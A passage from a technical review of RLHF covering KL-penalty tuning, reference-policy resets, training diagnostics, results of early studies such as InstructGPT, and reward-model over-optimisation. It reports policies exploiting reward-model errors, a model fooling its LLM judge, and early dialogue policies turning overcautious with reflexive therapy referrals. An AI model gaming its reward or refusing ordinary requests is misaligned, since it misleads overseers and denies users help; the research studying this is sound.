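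Recent values of the KL coefficient are therefore not very informative by themselves. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) used 0.01 with k3 for agents that operate terminals, graphical interfaces and code repositories. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) used 0.03, also with k3, for agents that search a graph of facts, with a reward that combines several weighted terms. Anyone copying a value should also copy the reward scaling, the estimator and its placement, and check that the run reaches a similar KL divergence.

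### Steering towards a chosen divergence

Even with identical settings, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

e = clip( (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2 )

next β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

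Suppose β is 0.1, the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The next β is 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. If the measured divergence were 5, the error would be −0.17 and β would fall to 0.098.

The clip limits changes in β to 2% per step, so β takes about 35 consecutive steps to double. One noisy measurement therefore does little harm, but the controller also responds slowly to a sudden jump in divergence. Targeting a given divergence makes runs comparable, but it doesn't show which divergence is best. If the reward doesn't push the policy as far as the target, β keeps falling until the penalty is negligible.

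### Choosing and resetting the reference policy

The reference policy is usually the supervised model from which reinforcement learning starts, as in *Clearing the FoG*, but it can change during training. *KARL* (2026), on training agents to search for knowledge, allows either the base model or an earlier checkpoint from the same run as the reference. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) keeps the initial model as the reference through every round to retain its behaviour.

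Resetting the reference policy to the latest policy lets training move further from the original model. As with repeated rounds of reward-weighted regression, if each of n phases reaches its optimum at β, the final policy is the optimum for β/n relative to the original reference. A single run at β/n has the same optimum, so any advantage of resets must come from how training reaches it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that the path a policy takes during training can matter enormously. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response with probability at least one in six. Under REINFORCE, that probability first becomes exponentially small while the average reward rises. The gradient then almost vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A fixed penalty does not prevent this, because a penalty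 weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is too weak to keep the best response's probability from collapsing during training. With resets, each phase can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate weight for each response, so noise does not cause the failure. It shows that the failure can happen, but does not establish how often it happens in language models.

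Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets improved training on Reddit summaries. They attribute this to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

Zhang and Ba replace sudden resets with a moving average. Their recommended setting moves the reference policy's weights 1% of the way towards the current policy's every ten steps. On OlympiadBench's competition mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a moving reference scored 53.9%, against 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. It also solved more problems than the GRPO model when each was given 16 attempts, so the gain did not come from reducing the variety of its answers.

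Each reset also lets the policy move further from the text a reward model was trained on. Resets are therefore easier to justify when a program can check the answers, or when people keep labelling responses from the latest policy.

### Whether checkable rewards still need the penalty

Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use the KL penalty and how strong to make it. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty when training with rule-based rewards. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on reasoning with tools, sets β to 0. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

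One argument for dropping the KL penalty is that a program that checks final answers remains accurate however far the policy moves, whereas a reward model may not. Without the penalty, the policy can also explore more freely, and training doesn't need memory for the reference policy, which takes about 14 gigabytes for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In Shah and colleagues' test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty scored best.

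That test used fresh samples. Large runs often generate responses on separate machines while training continues, so the samples come from an outdated policy. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles this way, runs without a penalty became unstable. Training stayed stable with a β of 0.005, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Zhang and Ba also needed a small positive β to avoid collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

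The penalty does not reliably prevent instability, though. *ARMOR* (2026) found that in long training runs, values of β up to 0.1 only delayed collapse, while β = 1 prevented it but stopped the model from improving. The result was the same with the k2 and k3 estimators, so the choice of estimator was not the cause.

Another reason to keep some penalty is to preserve a variety of strategies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which several strategies can solve a problem. Without a penalty, the policy collapses to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In this model, an arbitrarily small positive β is enough to avoid the collapse. This is consistent with the earlier result that the target keeps the original proportions among equally rewarded answers.

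Some recent methods apply the penalty only to the behaviour they are meant to preserve. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two policies only on correct responses, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 to two correct answers and 0.6 to a wrong one. A policy that assigns them 0.75, 0.25 and 0 receives no penalty, although its ordinary KL divergence from the reference is 0.92 nats. The penalty applies only if the policy changes the three-to-one ratio between the correct answers.

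The multi-agent study applies k2 with a coefficient of 0.1 only to tokens whose advantage is exactly zero, where the reward provides no training signal. It also trains on the initial model's own answers to about 2,500 general prompts per round, much as PPO-ptx trained on pretraining text.

For short runs on fresh samples with a reliable checker, the evidence favours starting with no penalty or a very small one. If the samples are outdated, a small penalty is a precaution with little downside. Dropping the penalty is much riskier with a learned reward model, which lacks the checker's reliability.

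### What to monitor

- **KL divergence from the original model.** Measure it on fresh samples, per response and per token, even when β is 0. After a reset, the divergence from the new reference policy starts again at zero and hides the total drift.
- **Divergence on other prompts.** The multi-agent study checks 170 held-out examples every ten steps. It measures the reversed divergence, which rises sharply if the policy abandons something the initial model used to write.
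- **The reward's standard deviation, and β if it varies.** A change in either alters how strongly the penalty acts.
- **Gradient size.** In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, a small model learned to fool the language model that judged its mathematics answers. The gradient grew sharply as the true accuracy collapsed.
- **Variety.** Track the entropy of the next-token distribution and the share of problems solved in many attempts, since single-attempt accuracy can rise while both fall.
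- **The age of the samples.** Compare the policy that generated each response with the one in training. DeepSeek discards responses with negative advantages when this divergence is too large.
- **Abilities outside the training task.** *Euston* treats a test of general ability as essential because its β of 0.001 leaves the policy so free to move.

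## What the main training runs achieved, 2019 to 2022

Four studies, three at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, provided much of the early evidence that training against a reward model with a KL penalty works. In each study, labellers preferred the trained policy to the model it started from. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because the policies also benefited from human judgments that were not used to train the supervised baselines.

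### Style from 5,000 choices

Ziegler and colleagues started with an easy task for the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model continued excerpts from books, and labellers chose the most positive or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Training the reward model on 5,000 of these choices was enough to change the model's style. On 1,024 new excerpts, each judged by three labellers, the trained policy beat the starting model 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description.

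Policies trained with 20,000 human choices were little better than those trained with 5,000, winning only 52% and 53% of comparisons with them. Human choices worked better than a ready-made reward, as the sentiment policy won 77% of comparisons with a policy trained to raise the score of a classifier for product reviews.

Whether 5,000 choices are enough depends on the standard. In a simulation with a smaller model and a known reward function, training on choices required 20,000 to 60,000 of them to reach nearly the same reward as training on the function directly.

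### Summaries that copied whole sentences

The same researchers then trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 choices made by labellers. They started the main policy from the pretrained model and used no human-written summaries to train it. The table shows how often labellers preferred the main policy's summaries to the alternatives.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
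|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model with reinforcement learning added | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The policy mostly copied its summaries from the source text, though by these figures they were far better than the ones Reddit users wrote for their own posts. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, and it still did worse than the simple rule of copying the first three sentences.

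Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, and 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements that the source supported. For the supervised model, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names.

The policy was also selective about what it copied. It copied the first three words of 28% of Reddit posts, but did so for only 0.2% of posts that began with a word such as "hi" or "so". The starting model also skipped such openings, so this is weak evidence that the reward model had learned anything beyond favouring copied text.

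The labelling explains much of the copying. Labellers had instructions to penalise information that was not in the source, but none about copying. The starting model sometimes copied sentences from the source, and these were accurate. Copied sentences are also much quicker to check than paraphrases, which explains the labellers' shortcut described earlier.

Labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, which accuracy alone cannot explain. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were not judging the kind of quality the researchers wanted. Length may also have mattered, since the policy's summaries had to be at least 55 tokens long and the comparisons did not control for length.

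### Why continuous labelling hid the problem

During training, labellers kept comparing samples from the latest policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing dataset. This kept the reward model's training data close to the policy's current outputs, but left little time to check the labels.

Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, mixed in test questions to catch careless work. These questions used samples from the starting model, so they became easier for labellers to tell from real ones as the policy changed. By the time a labeller failed the checks, some of their choices might already have trained the reward model.

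The researchers measured label quality only afterwards. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with labellers only 38% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement among themselves and 25% for random guessing. (The 46% given earlier comes from the paper's main text, but its appendix lists 46% as the agreement between two labellers.) The final evaluation used the same pool of labellers, so it could not reveal the mismatch.

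Fresh labels seemed to help with summaries, though not with style. A policy trained on labels collected throughout training won 64% of Reddit comparisons and 65% of news comparisons against one trained only on labels for the starting model's samples. But runs varied a lot. On Reddit, a policy trained with 30,000 labels beat the 60,000-label policy 60% of the time. The fresh labels and the starting-model labels also came through the same rushed system, so the experiment did not test whether slower labelling would have prevented the copying.

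Labellers also had no way to stop a run that had gone wrong. In one run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy was trained to write fluent text that would get the lowest ratings. Labellers were following instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

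### Slower labelling and better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues changed the labelling process for their 2020 study. They sent labellers comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model between batches on all the labels collected so far. They trained the labellers, kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

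The dataset reached about 65,000 comparisons between two summaries. On one subset, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because random guessing between two options gives 50%, but the large gap between the two rates had disappeared.

Labellers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times larger, and about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

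Longer summaries can cover more of a post, and the policies had learned to write close to the limit of 48 tokens. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, then set the lengths equal in the regression. This lowered the larger policy's score to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

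This time the policy did not learn to copy. About 49% of the adjacent word pairs in the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries matched the post in order before reinforcement learning, and 46% did afterwards. Better labels may not be the only reason, because these policies started from a supervised summariser. In the 2019 experiments, a policy that also started from one copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit, even with the poor labels.

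Stiennon and colleagues trained the models only on Reddit posts but also tested them on news articles. Labellers scored each summary from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, reinforcement learning on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
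| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The reinforcement-learning policy nearly matched the model trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. Copying an article's first three sentences still scored best, so the researchers read the 20 cases, out of 143, where labellers most strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The 2019 labellers' preference for copied news text may therefore have been partly reasonable.

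### InstructGPT on customers' requests

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the requests OpenAI's customers made, mostly for open-ended writing, answers to questions and brainstorming. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

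GPT-3 had no training on instructions, so these figures combine the effects of all three stages. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model is a better measure of what the reward model and PPO added. But this comparison isn't entirely fair to supervised fine-tuning, because the later stages trained on prompts more like those in the test, which came from customers. Customers supplied all the prompts for PPO and 80% of those for the reward model, while labellers wrote 89% of those for supervised fine-tuning.

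On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of true and informative answers rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 27% after supervised fine-tuning. It reached 75% with PPO and 69% with PPO-ptx, the version that mixes in pretraining text. The gain was smaller when the prompt told the models to decline to answer if unsure, with PPO scoring 38% and PPO-ptx 49%, against 26% for the supervised model.

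In the same study, labellers gave the highest scores to models trained with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 to 0.02, and low scores to those trained with a coefficient of 0 or 2.

### Weekly updates for a dialogue model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained dialogue models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn.

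The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons came from a model without reinforcement learning. Another 52,000 came from a system that usually sampled 16 responses and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 came from reinforcement-learning policies, which the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks. For each update, they trained a new reward model and policy on all the data collected so far, so updates were less frequent than in the continuous system of 2019.

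The updates were meant to provide comparisons between good responses, which the reward model needs in order to rank a strong policy's output. Such comparisons are harder to predict, and the final reward model was 74% accurate on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the weekly data, but it also had about 20% more data and better settings than the earlier one. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with identical settings. They trained one policy's reward model on the first 44,000 comparisons and the other's on about 15,000 from each of the three sets. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

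This is good evidence that better data improves the policy even when the amount of data does not increase. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 system and the crowdworkers had probably also improved over the course of the project.

Anthropic chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, not for how often they agreed with its researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. The policies still improved by the crowdworkers' standards, but the researchers may have had different standards. For example, crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links.

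### Losses on standard tests

In the InstructGPT tests described earlier, PPO-ptx recovered most of the lost accuracy when the prompt included worked examples. It recovered less without them. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
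| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The supervised model had already lost most of the points on DROP before reinforcement learning began, and PPO-ptx did not recover them. On translation, most of the loss appeared with PPO, and PPO-ptx recovered about two-thirds of it.

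Bai and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their larger models, without mixing in pretraining text. After reinforcement learning, their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it contained some, while smaller models got worse. The 52-billion-parameter model also improved at Python programming after training on ordinary conversation, although adding code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

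Two differences between the studies may explain this. Anthropic's models skipped supervised training on demonstrations, the stage where InstructGPT lost most of its points on HellaSwag before PPO-ptx restored them. Most of Anthropic's tests were also multiple choice, while InstructGPT's largest losses came on tests that required a written answer. TriviaQA, the one test on which Anthropic's large models did not improve, also requires written answers. Multiple-choice scores alone are therefore a poor check for this kind of damage.

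### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic also collected about 44,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses. Reward models trained only on these data did much worse than chance on the helpfulness data, and vice versa, because the most helpful response to a harmful request is often to comply.

Early policies trained on both sets became too cautious, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to how they collected the data. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful response at each turn, and the conversation continued from there. The dataset therefore contained examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and flat refusals scored well and were easy to learn.

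Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning reduced the problem. The researchers also recommend asking crowdworkers to choose the best response even when they are testing for harm. Larger reward models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

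OpenAI's labellers prioritised helpfulness when they ranked training responses, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The trained models usually followed harmful instructions. The largest InstructGPT model wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be as biased and offensive as possible (an average toxicity score of 0.40 against 0.29), but less toxic text when asked to be respectful (0.20 against 0.23).

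### Reinforcement learning or better data

The table shows the comparison in each study that comes closest to separating the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the data.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Difference in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Supervised model with and without reinforcement learning, each against the first three sentences | Won 25% with and 3% without on Reddit, 15% and 11% on news | 60,000 human choices |
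| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B policy and 13B supervised model, each against human-written summaries | Won 61% and 43% | About 65,000 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175B InstructGPT against the 175B supervised model | Won 73% | Rankings for 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers |
| Bai and colleagues | Two 52B policies with the same training method | Crowdworkers preferred the one with mixed data | Same amount, from better models |

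In each of the first three comparisons, one model was trained using human judgments that the other lacked. A fair test would have labellers spend the same amount of time writing demonstrations for the other model. For InstructGPT, those demonstrations would also need to cover customers' prompts. The Anthropic study shows the value of better data under a fixed method, but it has no supervised model trained on the same data.

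All four main evaluations also lack a baseline model fine-tuned with supervised learning on the responses that labellers preferred. This baseline would have needed no new labels because it used the same human judgments, although it would have ignored the rejected responses.

The choice of supervised data also mattered a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. These models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons, respectively, with the model trained on about 13,000 demonstrations.

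Some evidence also suggests that the reward model mattered more than PPO. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n, which samples several summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest reward. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries similar in quality, even though best-of-n uses no reinforcement learning and stayed closer to the supervised model in KL divergence.

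## How policies over-optimise a reward model

A reward model learns from a limited sample of text, so it overrates some responses. Training a policy against it makes both the overrated responses and the good ones more likely. Over-optimisation begins when further training increases the share of overrated responses more than the share of good ones, so the reward score keeps rising while quality falls.

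### Summaries that scored better and read worse

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy could be optimised against a reward model before its summaries got worse. They used PPO to train policies against an early version of their reward model at a range of KL coefficients, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. One policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the supervised model. Policies that had moved a little way from the supervised model wrote better summaries than it did. Policies that had moved further scored higher on the reward model, but labellers liked their summaries less, and eventually the scores became anti-correlated with human judgement.

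Ordinary accuracy figures do little to reveal this. When labellers made small edits to improve summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a second group of people did (84.1%). But when the edits shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, and a policy can exploit this bias towards length by writing longer summaries.

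ROUGE, an older automatic metric, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When the researchers chose among samples by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a reward model. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries, but only about 50% of the time on those of the policy trained with human feedback, which is no better than chance.

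### A second reward model as a judge

Collecting human comparisons at every stage of a run is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues tried a cheaper test. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model as the reward for PPO and the other only to score the results. A gap between the two models' scores shows that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first model, much as a gap between training and test error shows overfitting.

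The two reward models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's score rose above the second's. Larger reward models were more robust. When small policies trained against reward models of their own size, a 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave their outputs low scores.

The test cannot detect errors that both halves share. The same crowdworkers labelled both halves, so their preference for responses with broken web links would raise both scores.

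### Why reward rises with the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues explain the square-root pattern mentioned earlier by considering a small change to the policy. Write the new probabilities as π_ref(1 + εh), where ε is small and h says which responses become more likely. Then

change in reward ≈ ε · average of h r

KL ≈ (ε²/2) · average of h²

For a small change of size ε in the policy's probabilities, the gain in expected reward is roughly proportional to ε and the KL divergence from the initial policy is roughly proportional to ε², so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. For example, suppose two responses have rewards of 0 and 1 and start with equal probabilities. Raising the better response's probability to 0.6 increases expected reward by 0.1 and gives a divergence of 0.020 nats. Raising it to 0.7 instead doubles the gain to 0.2 but gives a divergence of 0.082 nats,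 about four times as large.

Bai and colleagues infer that most of their training stayed in the range where this approximation holds. If the approximation alone explained the pattern, the pattern should fade as policies move tens of nats away, because that is a large change in a response's probability.

The normal-distribution formula given earlier, s√(2 KL), produces the same pattern, and it doesn't require the changes to be small. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy can gain more than this when rewards are normally distributed. This confirms, for that case, Bai and colleagues' guess that the square-root line might be an upper limit.

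### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

Best-of-n also optimises a reward model, and its KL divergence has a simple formula. Rank every possible response by its score, and let u be the fraction of samples from the starting model that score lower. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, the other n − 1 must all rank lower, so the density of u is n uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so

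KL = average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) · average of ln u

Under best-of-n, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 10.0 |

The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score. Each extra nat of KL divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so best-of-n stays close to the starting model at any practical n.

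### An artificial judge

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes far more judgements than people can supply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

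One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge".

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, described as swirling air | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a structural weakness | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model also makes errors, such as rating the pothole above the sponge. The experiments measure how far a proxy differs from the gold model that labelled its training data. They don't measure errors in human labels, such as those that led the 2019 models to copy sentences.

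### Where the two curves peak

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell along smooth curves. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves with two formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence. Both formulas use fitted constants α and β (this β is not the KL coefficient). Setting a formula's slope to zero gives the peak of its curve.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
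| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β ln d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

The highest best-of-n score occurs at a distance of α/(2β), though one caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the score itself. The last row implies that best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

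Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting model.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to over-optimise. A divergence of 10 nats is extreme for best-of-n but modest for PPO, so the proxy score is a better basis than KL divergence for comparing the two. Plotted against the proxy score, the gold scores of the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

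### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

Policies over-optimised larger proxies less. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. A small fall in β moves the peak a long way. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats with a score of 1.36. Reducing β to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats and raises the score to 1.79.

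More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the data helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and improved less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the proxy faster. The researchers warn that this may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

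Aouad and colleagues returned to the question of data in 2026, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score each could achieve. Their theory predicts a gain proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If ln M is the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by only 12%.

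For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √ln M when the labels were noisy. The evidence that the best gold score grows very slowly with M is therefore strong, but the square root is less certain.

The theory also suggests letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would raise it by about 2.3 nats. This limit can't be applied directly to PPO, because the tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of samples from the starting model, both of which use KL divergence more efficiently than PPO does.

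### Whether the KL penalty helps

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several KL penalties, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs but the same gold scores. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping an unpenalised run early. Gao and colleagues saw signs that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

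Even if the result is general, the penalty is still useful because early stopping requires knowing when to stop. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16, while with the best KL coefficient it rose to 16.81. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result, since Laidlaw and colleagues did not stop the unpenalised runs at their best point.

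Over-optimisation also depends on the type of regularisation. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), rewarding randomness instead of closeness to a reference policy led to over-optimisation, while training with a KL penalty remained stable at a higher learning rate.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model explains why true quality rises more slowly than the score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of any gain in score that is real is

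variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. That share stays the same however high the score goes, so this kind of error cannot make quality fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even after it stops helping.

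*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the size of the reward model's error depends on quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for responses with quality above 1 or below −1, and adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Its error averages zero at every level of quality, yet most of the very high scores go to mediocre responses. Average quality is 0.74 among responses that score above 1, but only 0.34 among those that score above 3.

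### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The main theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns an extreme case, in which a policy gains unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while its true quality stays at that model's level.

How far a policy can over-optimise a reward model depends on how common very large reward errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose a policy gives responses with errors above t a total probability of 10/t. Each error adds more than t to the reward, so together they raise the average reward by about 10 or more. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the reference model for two kinds of tail.

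| Threshold t | KL if the chance of a larger error is 1/t³ | KL if the chance is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same reward from ever rarer and more extreme errors, and the KL divergence it needs to do so approaches zero, whereas with the light tail it stays near 10 nats. The heavy tail also makes the partition function Z infinite at every positive KL coefficient, so the KL-regularised objective has no best policy.

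True quality stays at its starting level only if the error is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, though the two need not be independent. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. At t = 1,000 in the example, the starting model would produce a suitable response once in a billion samples. Kwa and colleagues consider the danger greater when the KL divergence has a fixed limit or target, because making a rare exploit more extreme then adds reward with no extra penalty.

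The paper also proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the KL coefficient approaches zero.

They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. Scores looked roughly normal for the smaller model on random tokens and for the larger one on text from a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best result 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

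The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, so it cannot rule out heavy tails. Still, the evidence suggests that these reward models do not meet the theorem's conditions. Ordinary over-optimisation needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that the reward model's errors depend on the text's quality.

### Penalties that respond more to rare text

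Clipping or otherwise bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case, although it can also discard real differences between good responses. Another option is to change the penalty. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

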